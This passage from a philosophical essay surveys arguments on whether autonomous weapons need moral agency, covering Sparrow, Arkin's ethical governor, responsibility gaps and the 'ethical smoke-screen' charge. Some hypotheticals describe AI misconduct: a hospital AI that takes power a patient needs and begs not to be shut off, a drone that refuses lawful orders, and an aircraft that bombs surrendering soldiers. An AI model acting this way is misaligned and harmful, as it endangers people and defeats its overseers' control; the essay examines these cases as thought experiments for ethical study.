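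Purves and colleagues argue that a soldier's private motives matter even though he acts for the state. They compare him to a police officer, whose intentions we care about even when she is only doing her job. They also note that every army accidentally recruits some sociopaths. Tolerating that is different from deciding to fight a war with large numbers of them, and buying thousands of autonomous weapons would be more like the second, because it would be a deliberate policy.

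The comparison with the sociopath is less convincing than it first appears. We expect a sociopath to behave badly when nobody is watching, and it's hard to set that expectation aside when a philosopher tells us his conduct is perfect. Some of our unease may therefore be about what he will do next. A machine might also be unreliable, but not because it is hiding cruelty, as we suspect the sociopath is.

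Soldiers also kill out of hatred, revenge or boredom. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues that it is better to send a machine that can't act for a wrong reason than soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Only ideal soldiers would be preferable in this respect, and Young thinks even their advantage could be challenged if machines would save lives. Two of the three philosophers who devised the argument later conceded part of this. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins write that the argument "cuts both ways", and that we would have to welcome machines in place of soldiers if most soldiers killed from evil motives.

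Young's preference depends on a further assumption, though. If nine pilots in ten act for good reasons, replacing all ten with machines removes nine good motives along with one bad one. This is an improvement only if killing from hatred is much worse than killing for no reason of one's own, which may well be true but needs an argument.

The premise that machines cannot act for reasons depends on what a reason is. On the Humean account, a machine would need a belief and a desire. On another account, it would need to see some fact as counting in favour of the act. Purves and colleagues argue that a machine can meet neither condition, while Semler thinks an unconscious machine might eventually act for reasons. Michael Robillard raises a different objection in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*. According to Skerker and colleagues, he holds that an autonomous weapon makes no genuine decisions and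 only carries out conditional orders that people programmed into it. On that view, we should examine the people's reasons. The commander in the convoy case may have had excellent reasons for attacking convoys, but none of them could have been about the taxi.

### The smart landmine

Purves and colleagues apply their argument to a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. This smart mine would choose whom to kill, but not for the right reasons. That is a moral fault an ordinary mine lacks, because an ordinary mine doesn't choose at all. They accept this conclusion but add that the smart mine would be better in one respect, since ordinary mines kill civilians indiscriminately.

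They therefore call their objection a *pro tanto* reason, one that always counts but can be outweighed by others. They consider it strong but say it could be outweighed if autonomous weapons made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers. With the imaginary error rates in the example, the objection would justify sending the soldier only if it outweighed 15 wrongful attacks in every hundred. Few people would accept that many deaths so that the remaining killings could be done for good reasons. If the machine were only slightly better, the objection might be enough to justify sending the soldier.

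The concession also helps with driverless cars. A car that can't avoid hitting one of two people may also lack a moral reason for choosing who dies. This would seldom happen, and the car might prevent many other deaths. A weapon meant to kill people faces the objection on every mission.

### Respect for the person who dies

While the judgment and reasons arguments concern what the machine lacks, other critics start from the person it kills. Christof Heyns, in a UN report quoted in Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018), argued that machines should not have the power of life and death because they "lack morality and mortality". Many campaigners appeal to dignity, arguing that respecting people requires whoever kills them to recognise them as human, which a machine can't do.

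Duncan Macintosh thinks robots could serve the rule of law better than people do, because engineers could make them enforce it without bias. A soldier from a despised minority might reasonably prefer such a robot to a racist pilot. Peter Asaro, a philosopher whom Skerker and colleagues cite, holds that laws of this kind are meant for humans to interpret, and that due process includes a right to question how a rule applies and to appeal to human understanding. This is a powerful point about courts, but in battle a human pilot doesn't give anyone a hearing either, although she might take pity on someone.

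Sparrow gives the argument a more exact form, using a 1972 essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel:

1. Even in war, whoever kills must treat the target as one person treats another.
2. When an autonomous weapon chooses the target, nobody stands in that relation to him.
3. Therefore using the weapon is wrong, however accurate it is.

Nagel wrote that what we intentionally do to someone must be "aimed at him as a subject". He thought an attacker could meet this requirement by attacking a man because he is a soldier who threatens her and sparing others because they are not. Skerker and colleagues suggest that Sparrow may have misread the requirement. They think it mainly concerns how the target is treated, meaning whether he is attacked for something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, and not for his ethnicity or for being in the wrong place. A good enough machine could make that distinction.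 If it did so better than soldiers do, civilians and prisoners might reasonably feel that it showed them more respect.

Bombs and mines pose a bigger problem for the second premise. A missile officer who fires at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know who is there. A mine kills whoever steps on it, and who that will be may not be settled when soldiers lay it. Either an officer can have the right relation to these victims, in which case she can also have it to the people her drone kills, or armies have been violating the requirement for a long time. Sparrow admits that this is a serious difficulty and that, unless the robot itself does the killing, we can treat it as the means by which an officer kills.

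Sparrow therefore relies on convention. Societies differ on what counts as desecrating a corpse, but desecration is still wrong because it expresses disrespect, even though the dead feel nothing. Sparrow thinks most people already see sending a robot to kill someone as treating that person "like vermin". Defenders of the weapons reply that it makes no difference to a victim whether the same missile comes from a drone or a piloted helicopter. Sparrow answers that if an officer kills by means of the drone, the drone is her weapon, so we have to judge the drone as well as the missile.

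Dean (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect*, doubts that the public's revulsion is as clear as this. In the 2013 survey that Sparrow used, 55 per cent of respondents opposed such weapons, but nobody asked them why. In a 2021 survey for Human Rights Watch, about 61 per cent were opposed, and 66 per cent of them, or about 40 per cent of all respondents, said that machines should not be allowed to kill. Some of these people may have felt only mild unease.

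Dean accepts that even a convention with no good basis can create a moral reason. Suppose an enemy believed that copper contaminated the soul and asked to be shot only with copper-free bullets. If such bullets worked equally well, an army would have some reason to use them. Dean considers this a fairly weak reason that more direct concerns for human life and dignity often override. That seems right, since hardly anyone would insist on copper-free bullets if they killed more bystanders.

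Jenkins and Purves replied to Sparrow in a 2016 paper, also called *Robots and Respect*, arguing that the moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion. But they later tried, with Michael Skerker, to explain what that difference might be.

### A contract between enemies

Skerker and colleagues start by asking why soldiers may kill each other at all. Their answer resembles one about the police. A lawful arrest doesn't wrong a suspect, because everyone has a duty to support just institutions and so gives up some claims against officers who follow the rules. Soldiers similarly give up a claim against enemy combatants, and they get permission to attack those combatants in return. From this the argument proceeds:

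1. Soldiers may kill each other because each has given up the right not to be targeted by enemy combatants who follow the rules.
2. People can give up such a right only to someone capable of bearing duties.
3. A machine cannot bear duties, because it cannot appreciate the value of a human life.
4. A commander cannot pass her permission to kill on to a machine.
5. Therefore an army wrongs every enemy soldier whom its autonomous weapon selects and kills.

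No soldier signs this contract, and Skerker and colleagues say only that we can "model" volunteers as accepting it. They leave conscripts aside. Some philosophers deny that soldiers fighting for an aggressor have the same permission to kill as those defending against it. Skerker and colleagues reply that no international authority can say definitively which side is just, so a permission for one side only would be unworkable. They also say their argument mainly explains why people recoil from killer robots, and can do so even if the contract theory is false, but explaining that reaction doesn't show that it is justified.

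They require a duty-bearer because they think the arrangement has to be reciprocal. We give up rights only to those who can recognise our interests and hold back for our sake, which an appliance cannot do. They say that an army would also wrong its enemies by sending trained dogs or children to kill them. The best objection is that a soldier might care much more about whether the attacker obeys the rules than whether it understands them. They answer that a person and a machine attacking in the same way would still be performing different actions.

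Skerker and colleagues argue that a machine can't understand the value of life because it has no life of its own to lose. People learn what death takes from others by knowing that they themselves will die and by caring about their own plans. A machine could obey moral rules, but it wouldn't grasp that they differ in kind from the rules of a game. Critics reply that a weapon that can't follow the law of war is only a tool, so its user does the killing, while one that can follow it must have the moral understanding that bearing duties requires. Skerker and colleagues answer that a machine could follow the law as well as soldiers do just by making fewer factual mistakes and reacting faster. This answer is sound, since the governor can already compare expected deaths without understanding what a death is.

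The hardest premise to defend is that a commander can't pass her permission to kill on to a drone. If enemy soldiers have agreed that she may kill them by lawful means, a drone might be one of those means. Skerker and colleagues compare her to an accountant who may read a client's papers but may not send them to another firm. But the accountant can run the papers through a computer program without asking the client. The argument works only if a drone is more like the other firm than the program.

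Skerker and colleagues object to machines that are sophisticated enough to take over the targeting but still can't bear duties. A soldier who fires a gun does the targeting himself. A missile officer on a submarine also decides for himself and can reflect on the seriousness of what he is doing, however far away his victims are. Skerker and colleagues grant that a simple autonomous weapon, too, is only a means.

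This argument applies only to weapons in the middle of the scale, so better ethical software could make a weapon more objectionable. A mine that explodes under anyone's foot doesn't violate the contract in this way. If engineers gave it enough software to pick out soldiers and spare children, the army might be handing the killing over to the mine, and would then wrong the soldiers it killed. If they went on to make the mine a full moral agent, soldiers could presumably give up to it their right not to be targeted, and the objection would disappear. Skerker and colleagues can still condemn the crude mine for killing civilians, and they take no position on whether their objection outweighs the good that autonomous weapons might do.

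### A machine that is no longer just a weapon

If engineers did build a full ethical agent, these objections would mostly no longer apply, but the machine might be more than just a weapon. Jenkins and Purves (2016) argue in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* that intelligent machines pose serious problems whether or not they are conscious. Machines without robust intelligence may lack abilities that moral decisions seem to need, such as empathy. Machines with those abilities might also have moral standing, which would make it questionable to create them to serve us.

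Sparrow (2012), in *Can machines be people?*, holds that moral agency and moral standing are unavoidably connected. To be a moral agent, a machine must be responsible for its actions. If it is responsible, people must be able to punish it, and so they could also punish it unjustly. Only something that can be wronged can be punished unjustly, so only something with the moral standing of a person can be a moral agent.

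Sparrow proposes a triage test for whether machines have become persons. During a power failure, a hospital's senior doctor must choose which of two patients to keep alive, because there is only enough electricity for one. Later, the battery of the hospital's diagnostic AI starts to fail, and the AI draws on the power that the surviving patient needs. Switching it off would destroy it permanently, and it begs the doctor not to. According to Sparrow, machines will have become persons when a reasonable doctor would find choosing between the patient and the machine about as difficult as choosing between the two patients, and might be haunted for years by having let the machine die. Feeling sorry for the machine is not enough, because people easily become attached to machines. Sparrow doubts that any machine could pass, since it would need a body and face expressive enough for us to take its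 suffering seriously.

Sparrow points out that commanders would have to protect a convoy drone that passed as carefully as they protect soldiers, so replacing soldiers with such drones would no longer be moral progress. Bystanders would also lose some protection. An army can send an ordinary drone for a closer look at the taxi, because it risks losing only equipment. If the drone were a person, its commander would have to weigh its life against the driver's, as she would with a human pilot.

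The drone could also refuse orders. Arkin and colleagues want robots to reject unethical orders, but a full agent might also reject lawful ones because it thought the war unjust or didn't want to die. Engineers might try to build one that always wanted to obey, but it would be hard to call its service voluntary, as it would be for a child raised to want only to die for the regiment.

One reply is to deny that moral agents must be able to suffer. The Gradient argues that a useful military robot would have to respond properly to blame. If doing so is enough for responsibility, and the robot can learn from blame without suffering, Sparrow's link between punishment and moral standing no longer holds. Semler's unconscious moral agent would fit this description, and an army might be free to treat it as expendable. But it would fall below Moor's top grade, and Skerker and colleagues would deny that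 it knew what a life was worth.

It may be impossible to tell whether an army's machine is a person. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood*, considers machines whose personhood is open to reasonable dispute. If we give them full rights, we may sacrifice human interests for things that have no interests, but if we don't, we may be mistreating persons. An army might risk a pilot to rescue a drone that feels nothing, or send a drone that is a person to be destroyed as equipment.

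### Whether the demand amounts to a ban

Few of these philosophers claim that only a full ethical agent may ever decide to kill. Purves and colleagues explicitly reject an absolute prohibition. Sparrow does want a treaty banning autonomous weapons, and compares the campaign for it to earlier ones against chemical weapons and cluster munitions. But he bases his case for a ban on what people now regard as disrespectful, and those attitudes could change.

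If governments adopted a rule today that only a full ethical agent may decide to kill, it would ban every weapon that chooses which people to kill, because no existing machine is known to be a full ethical agent and no test of behaviour could show that one was. The rule would still allow drones that leave the choice of human targets to a person, and guns that shoot down only missiles.

In the long run, the rule would allow artificial soldiers that were full moral agents. An army could still want them for their speed and accuracy, just as it wants good human pilots even though it may not treat them as expendable. It would have to give them some way to refuse to serve, and accept that some would refuse. This exception would not help a government that wanted cheap machines that always obey, so requiring full moral agency would ban the weapons that armies are trying to build.

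## The case that a lower grade is enough

People who think a weapon can do with less than full moral agency defend at least three different positions:

- The comparative view: a machine may choose its targets if it breaks the law of war less often than soldiers do.
- The tool view: a weapon only has to be reliable, because the people who built it and sent it have already made the moral decision.
- The graded view: the grade a weapon needs rises with how much its setting leaves undecided.

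Someone could hold all three, but they have different premises, and an objection to one may leave the others standing.

### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

The comparative argument, which Arkin has defended for years, runs roughly like this:

1. What matters most in the conduct of war is how many people suffer unlawful harm.
2. Soldiers often break the law of war, and training will not stop them.
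3. A machine could break it less often.
4. Armies may therefore use such a machine, and may even have a duty to.

The machine doesn't have to be a moral agent. Arkin writes in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that engineers need not reproduce all human moral faculties to meet this standard. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target. It may have better sensors than a person, and it feels neither fear nor anger. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already believe. Arkin cites this as a likely factor in the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

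The evidence for the second premise comes largely from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. Arkin reports that about 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants, and 17 per cent thought that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. He also reports that 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Duck of Minerva's *Ethical Robots on the Battlefield?* describes citing this survey as one of the most common moves in the debate.

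The figures are disturbing, but they don't give a rate to compare with a machine's. "Mistreated" meant needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone, so the survey does not show how often soldiers killed unlawfully. Many of the other questions were about attitudes. There is no figure for the machine, because Arkin's team tested the governor only in a simulator.

Arkin also counts soldiers' reluctance to fire among their failings. In one set of interviews from the Second World War, only 15 per cent of 400 men had shot at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had the chance. Historians dispute that figure, but if it is even partly right, some people survived because a soldier couldn't bring himself to shoot, and a machine would have no such reluctance.

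Arkin's claim about robots fighting more ethically than people covers only wars between states and narrow, well-defined situations. Arkin does not propose such robots for current counterinsurgency campaigns, and also supported a moratorium until the technology meets international standards.

### What a fair comparison would measure

Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that we should compare people who use autonomous weapons with people who fight without them. Every weapon needs people to support it. A robotic rifleman, for example, might need a roboticist, a programmer and an armourer, and its record would depend on all of them.

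The comparison should also count total harm, not just harm per attack. Suppose pilots attack wrongly in 4 strikes out of 100 and drones in only 2. If the army orders 300 strikes instead of 100 because it no longer has to risk its pilots, wrongful attacks rise from 4 to 6. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA), Riesen answers a similar worry, that safer wars will be more frequent, by saying that it applies to every technology that protects soldiers and that the size of the effect is an empirical matter. That is true, but the comparative view also depends on an empirical claim, so its defenders can't leave the effect out.

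A lower total can also be unfair to the people who face the remaining risk. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, illustrate this with a population of 20 million, adapting an example from the philosopher James Lenman:

| Policy | Each person's risk of dying | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
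| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F causes fewer deaths than E, but it makes the risk to a million people five times higher for the benefit of everyone else. A drone would do something similar if it made fewer errors overall but kept mistaking the farmers of one district for fighters. That drone would look better if we only counted violations. Policy G is also unequal, but nobody is worse off under it than before.

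A machine that lowered everyone's risk would not thereby have the authority to decide. A retired judge may reach better verdicts than a sitting judge, but her verdicts aren't binding. A good record establishes competence, but some philosophers also want a killer to act for the right reasons. Most of them admit that saving enough lives could outweigh their objection. The comparative argument is therefore strong where the difference in lives saved is large and well established, but no such difference has yet been shown for weapons that attack people.

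### The tool view

Defenders of the tool view don't need the machine to have any moral qualities. They argue:

1. A weapon that cannot choose its own ends is not a moral agent.
2. The people who set its ends and limits make the moral decisions.
3. A weapon therefore only has to carry out those decisions lawfully and reliably.

Lucas (2013) writes in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies* that "we neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical." Riesen describes the hardware and software as an extension of judgments people made beforehand, for example about what counts as surrender and how much collateral damage is acceptable. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, compares the weapon to an institution, arguing that if people have worked out a decision procedure, it makes no moral difference whether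 software or clerks carry it out.

Lucas would still require the weapon to comply with the law at least as reliably as people performing the same task in similar circumstances. Testers would measure human performance in advance. But Lucas also says that nobody may delegate the decision to attack solely to a machine without human oversight. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the view, because nobody worries about delegating a decision to a tool. Perhaps Lucas means this rule as a precaution for the people involved, since a commander who isn't watching can't correct a fault.

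Simpson and Müller ask how reliable the tool must be, and they call this required reliability its tolerance level. Engineers don't have to build a bridge to withstand a flood expected once in 300 years if the money would do more good elsewhere, and nobody is to blame if such a flood sweeps the bridge away. For some products, such as a malaria drug that may cause hallucinations in 1 patient in 1,000, a single failure doesn't show that the product is defective.

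A regulator might likewise allow a weapon to attack one noncombatant for every 100 combatants. Officials would be to blame if they failed to regulate it properly, engineers if they built it below the standard, and commanders if they used it outside the conditions it was approved for. If all of them did their jobs, some civilians would still die and nobody would be to blame, although somebody might owe compensation.

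Simpson and Müller don't leave the regulator free to choose any number. Let *r₁* be the risk of unjust death that an all-human army would impose on the enemy's civilians, and *r₂* the risk from an army with autonomous weapons. The weapons must meet two conditions:

- *r₂* < *r₁*
- *r₂* is as low as is technologically feasible.

An army therefore may not protect its own soldiers by increasing the danger to foreign civilians. Simpson and Müller compare the weapons to a dam that might burst but makes the villagers below it safer from floods. The comparison works if the valley would have flooded anyway. But if an army sends drones on a raid it would never have risked pilots on, there would have been no raid without the drones, and the first condition should use that as the baseline.

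The second condition may be stricter than it looks. If having a person check the drone's targets would reduce the risk further, an army that has time for the check but skips it would seem to violate the condition.

On the tool view, a weapon can have a higher grade of agency and still be a tool. Simpson and Müller suggest that the important change comes when a system can choose its own goals. A drone that reasoned about proportionality would still be a tool if people had set its goals. This is harder to say of a weapon run by a language model, because such models can adopt intermediate goals that their makers neither chose nor foresaw.

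### Reliable where, and in whose hands?

Wood argues that no weapon has a single tolerance level. A rifle that hardly ever jams in a laboratory will jam more often in a sandy desert, though less often there if a trained marine keeps clearing the sand out. A weapon's reliability is therefore best judged for a particular task, place and user.

A weapon can also be predictable and still hit the wrong target. Wood's example is a missile that homes in on the strongest radio source in its path and usually can't tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If a commander fires it where both are operating and it destroys the civilian one, the missile has worked as designed, and she was negligent to use it there.

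The US Navy's Captor, a mine from the late 1970s that released a homing torpedo, shows how people can manage such a limited weapon. The Navy claimed the mine could recognise Soviet attack submarines by their sound. Schieman points out in *The Soldier's Share* that being a Soviet submarine is not enough to justify an attack, since the two countries might be at peace. The mine could not detect whether they were, so commanders had to supply the missing judgment by choosing when and where to lay it.

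The tool view is most convincing here. It becomes less convincing as the weapon's surroundings become harder to predict, as with the taxi in the convoy case.

### The graded view in three settings

The graded view starts from that difficulty:

1. Settings differ in how many morally important questions they leave open when the weapon is launched.
2. Somebody or something must answer those questions competently before the weapon fires.
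3. If no person can answer them in time, the weapon needs a high enough grade to do so.

The Aegis system on American warships usually recommends targets to an operator. Schieman explains that the navy generally reserves its fully automatic mode for last-ditch defence at close range, where people react too slowly and an incoming missile flies quite differently from a passing airliner. An implicit ethical agent with fixed limits on speed, direction and range seems to be enough there, because people have settled almost everything that matters beforehand. At longer range, an aircraft's identity is much less certain, and the same limits would not be enough.

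Wood suggests that an army could send autonomous drones to clear an enemy trench that civilians left long ago, within strict limits of place and time, without anyone supervising each attack. Artillery crews may shell the same trench without making a new judgment for every round. Unlike a shell, though, a drone has a camera that may clearly show a man with his hands up a few metres away. The law requires feasible precautions, and the camera makes more of them feasible, so the drone should at least recognise surrender and serious wounds and break off, as minimally-just AI would. It would still be an implicit agent, though a more capable one than the ship's gun.

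On a crowded street where fighters wear ordinary clothes, a man running towards a checkpoint may be attacking it or fleeing. The weapon would have to judge who is taking part in the fighting and whether the likely harm to everyone else is excessive, in combinations of circumstances that nobody listed in advance. That seems to require an explicit ethical agent that reliably acts on its conclusions. The governor can't make these judgments, and language models can discuss them but don't yet act on them reliably enough, so for now a person has to decide.

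The convoy case shows how quickly one setting can turn into another. It would resemble the trench if the taxi and the buildings were gone, and it would be closer to the street if a full bus were alongside. A weapon approved for the easier setting needs some way to detect that it has left that setting, even if only a crude rule for when to call the operator.

Miller made a similar argument in 2025, but graded the human supervision instead of the machine, which Miller thinks can never recognise moral reasons. If a supervisor has time to make an informed judgment about each target, it may be acceptable to let the weapon attack unless she overrides it. In a mass attack by enemy aircraft far from any civilians, she may only have time to decide whether to start or stop the whole defence, and that could still be justified. The hardest case is a single attacker near civilians who will cause a massacre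 unless the weapon fires before anyone can think. Miller calls this a dilemma whose answer may vary from one war to another.

Miller would prohibit weapons that nobody can override, and sees hardly any reason to build them when a supervised version is possible. Armies do have a reason, because the enemy may jam the link to the operator. Jamming may not matter much in the trench, but it is a good reason not to send the drone into the street.

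### The responsibility gap

All three views have to answer an objection from Sparrow's 2007 paper *Killer Robots*. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but it is unclear whom to try here:

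1. An army may fight only in ways that leave someone justly responsible for wrongful deaths.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they took care and warned the army of the risks, because they built the machine to learn and make choices they couldn't predict.
3. The commander is not responsible, because her orders did not determine the machine's choice.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
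5. Therefore an army may not use such machines.

The gap in responsibility appears only in the middle of the scale. The user is responsible for what a simple weapon does, and a full moral agent is responsible for its own actions. Sparrow thinks a machine in between would resemble a child soldier, independent enough that its superiors can't be blamed for what it does but not mature enough to take the blame itself.

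Simpson and Müller draw the opposite conclusion from that comparison. When the child soldiers of the Lord's Resistance Army kill people, hardly anyone doubts that its leader, Joseph Kony, is responsible, along with the adults who armed the children. Similarly, someone who lets a learner drive off alone is responsible for doing so, even if she can almost drive.

The third premise also rests on a confusion between control over each choice and control over whether the harm can happen. The commander didn't choose the column, but she could have kept the aircraft on the ground or required it to get approval before attacking people. If she knew the aircraft was unpredictable, she knew the most important fact about the risk she was taking.

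Schieman reaches the same conclusion from military law. Under the First Additional Protocol, commanders can be responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they had information that should have warned them and did not do what they could to prevent the crimes. Schieman's example is Steven Green, an American soldier who murdered an Iraqi family after telling both a psychiatrist and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Green was guilty, and the officers who left him armed were also guilty in a different way. Officers who left a machine armed despite similar warnings would be just as much at fault, even though the machine itself would not be guilty. Schieman expects autonomous weapons to increase the burden on commanders, who will have to understand the limits of much more complicated subordinates.

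These replies work well when somebody has been careless. Suppose instead that the aircraft had accepted every surrender in 10,000 realistic trials and that everyone had taken proper care. Robillard would call the bombing an accident, like any other unforeseeable malfunction. If the machine really were an agent, Robillard says, it would bear responsibility in proportion to its autonomy. On this view, the idea of a machine that decides without being responsible is incoherent.

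Sparrow could object that the second description leaves part of the blame with something nobody can punish. But the first description is more plausible for the weapons that exist now. Nobody could have stopped the Russian drone that killed three civilians at a Ukrainian petrol station, but that hardly excuses the people who sent it there.

It may be very hard to identify those people. A commenter on Robillard's post made the general point that even if responsibility always belongs to someone, a long chain of designers, trainers and officers can leave a practical gap when a court tries to assign it.

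### Sharing the blame, or accepting it in advance

Miller's remedy for the practical gap is joint responsibility. When an analyst identifies a target, a commander gives the order and an operator fires, each acts to bring about a result that they all intend and none could achieve alone. Each is therefore jointly responsible with the others for that result. Armies could design these roles so that legal duties match moral ones, and courts could hold the whole unit liable for a terrible outcome to which many people contributed a little.

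In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. This would give the victims' families a named person to hold responsible, and it might make a general think harder before agreeing. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone blameworthy. If the general had been as careful as anyone could be, punishing her would be closer to enforcing an agreement than to doing justice.

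Riesen sees an advantage in spreading responsibility. If a panel of eleven ethicists, civilians and commanders wrongly approves a strike, each member bears less guilt than a single commander would, and Riesen thinks that doubling a person's guilt, like doubling their pain, makes it more than twice as bad. Riesen grants that sharing responsibility might make drone pilots careless, but says it can't affect how an autonomous weapon behaves. Sharing responsibility can still affect the people who design and test the weapon, who may check its work less carefully if each expects only a small share of the blame.

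### Machines that respond to blame

Cogley, writing in The Gradient, rejects Sparrow's claim that nobody could hold the machine responsible, and thinks Simpson and Müller answered an easier question than Sparrow's. If an army trained a battalion so well that it met both of Simpson and Müller's conditions, and one of its soldiers then committed a war crime, we would still want to know whether she deserved punishment. Cogley says we would want to know the same about a machine that really chose whether to stay within its limits.

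Cogley's robot would have moral abilities only in its own line of work. It would feel no pain, so it would not be a moral patient, and an army could still send it in place of soldiers. Its "machine guilt" would let it learn from criticism. When we blame a wrongdoer, we tell her that her act was wrong and invite her to acknowledge it. Cogley thinks the robot would deserve blame if it could understand this, admit the fault and change. People could also disable or destroy it to express condemnation. This would not strictly be punishment, because it wouldn't harm the robot, but it could serve many of the same purposes.

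This view goes further than the accountability without responsibility that Floridi and Sanders proposed, because the robot has to understand criticism in some functional sense. It answers Sparrow best if punishment is meant to prevent the next crime, though Cogley admits that engineers might then skip punishment and just tell the robot what it did wrong. If punishment is also meant to show the enemy that their dead mattered, the message comes from the people who condemn the act, and they give up little by destroying equipment.

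People may be too willing to blame a machine. Cogley describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie wrongly told participants that they had lost a game. In a survey afterwards, 65 per cent held the robot at least partly accountable, while none said the same of a vending machine. But hidden experimenters had been controlling Robovie throughout. An inquiry into a wrongful strike could make the same mistake, so it should examine the commander and the manufacturer before it blames the drone.

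## Does ethical software legitimise delegating killing?

The scales of moral agency describe what a machine can do. Moor pointed out that before we let a machine decide, we have to ask whether it is appropriate to use it, as well as whether it is competent. A robot might be better than a woman at choosing her next meal, but she would probably want to choose for herself, and with good reason. We don't usually let other adults make our ethical decisions either, however wise they are.

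A weapon's grade is therefore separate from its authority. An ordinary civilian is a full ethical agent but has no authority to bomb the convoy, while a traffic light has the authority to stop cars because a government gave it that role, even though it understands nothing. Authority depends on who appointed the decision-maker, whose interests are at stake and who will answer for the result, and better software changes little of that.

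The meal is an easy case because the woman will eat it herself. The taxi driver has no say in the attack, whoever decides on it, so the commander can't defend her authority in the same way. Her authority comes from the state that appointed her and the law under which she can be tried.

Moor also allowed that people might sometimes be so biased or incompetent that it would be right to use a machine instead, for example to distribute aid after a hurricane. Someone who thinks soldiers behave badly enough could make the same argument for autonomous weapons. But a government can authorise a machine to distribute aid on behalf of the people who need it, whereas nobody acts on the taxi driver's behalf by risking his life.

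### The smoke-screen charge

Some critics think ethical software hides this lack of authority. Fleischman (2015), in *Just say “no!” to lethal autonomous robotic weapons*, calls research on Arkin's ethical governor immoral and describes it as an "ethical smoke-screen" that legitimises work on the weapons. The charge runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to hand the decision to kill to a machine, however well the machine decides.
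2. Ethical software makes handing it over seem acceptable to the public and to the engineers themselves.
3. Armies are more likely to build and use weapons that seem acceptable.
4. Therefore people who develop the software help to bring about a wrong, and they should refuse to do it.

Fleischman suspects that the research eases the consciences of those who take military money to do it. Fleischman recommends the example of David Parnas, a software engineer who publicly withdrew from the American "Star Wars" missile defence project in 1985.

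The first premise rests partly on the view of Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who thought it obscene to substitute a computer for any human function that involves respect and understanding. Fleischman adds that someone who gives up responsibility for killing turns herself into a machine. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev drew back partly because each knew he would be held responsible for the disaster. This illustrates well why responsibility matters, but it is less relevant to a strike on a convoy, because the two leaders were deciding whether to start a nuclear war and had days to think.

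Fleischman has another complaint which, unlike the smoke-screen objection, assumes the governor works. Weapons that seem to make war cleaner also make it easier to start, so they might reduce the killing in each war but cause more wars. If machines always fought by the rules, war would become "domesticated", an accepted and permanent part of life. Fleischman thinks the governor is a fantasy but considers its feasibility beside the main point, so evidence that it worked well would not change the conclusion.

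Noto La Diega (2018), in *The Artificial Conscience of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, calls such software a "mere marketing ruse" and a form of "ethical washing". The paper gives five arguments against building ethics into machines:

- Law and ethics are separate systems, and design now works like a kind of law, so ethics doesn't belong in design.
- Built-in values steer people towards options that designers chose, and weaken their ability to choose for themselves.
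- Legislators choose values in public and answer to voters, while programmers choose them in private and often work for companies that answer to nobody outside.
- Extra moral commands may conflict with one another or with the machine's main task.
- Ethics depends on feelings and desires, which machines lack.

The argument about separate systems is weak. Even if law and ethics are separate, engineers can encode either, and the governor's permanent prohibitions come from the law of war. The argument about programmers is stronger. Noto La Diega asks whose values should decide whether to kill 600 civilians to hit 14 al-Qaeda leaders, and no programmer has the standing to answer. But with the governor, military officers set the limits on civilian deaths, so this objection applies more to a language model whose values come from a company. None of the five arguments shows that anybody uses ethical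 software as marketing. That claim is about motives and sales, so it needs evidence such as advertisements or procurement documents.

Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, makes a more recent version of the charge in *On the new demise of ethics*, and it doesn't depend on anyone's dishonesty. Schwarz argues that people who treat ethics as a technical process come to see killing as a problem to optimise and stop feeling the weight of the decision. At a 2024 conference in Washington, a panel from the armed forces, government and industry said that AI weapons would make future wars precise and humane as well as extremely lethal. The head of a company that makes targeting software said, "we're the peace activists!" Companies use moral language to promote AI weapons, but one panel isn't enough evidence to tell how much difference that language makes.

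### Does it make deployment likelier?

The smoke-screen charge combines a moral claim, that ethical software doesn't make it right to deploy the weapons, with a causal claim, that the software makes armies more likely to deploy them. Similarly, a company might advertise airbags to sell a car that is still dangerously fast, even though the airbags save lives. Either claim could be true without the other. Arkin thinks armies ought to use a weapon that breaks the law of war less often than soldiers do, and so could accept the causal claim.

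Armies have not needed ethical software as an excuse to use autonomous weapons. Israel's Harpy has targeted radars since the 1990s, and the Russian drone that killed three people at a petrol station apparently had nothing in it to protect bystanders. The Red Cross warned in a position paper (published as ICRC 2026) that armies were loosening their limits on where they use autonomous weapons and against what targets. Arkin's ethical governor is unlikely to have caused this, since his team tested it only in a simulator.

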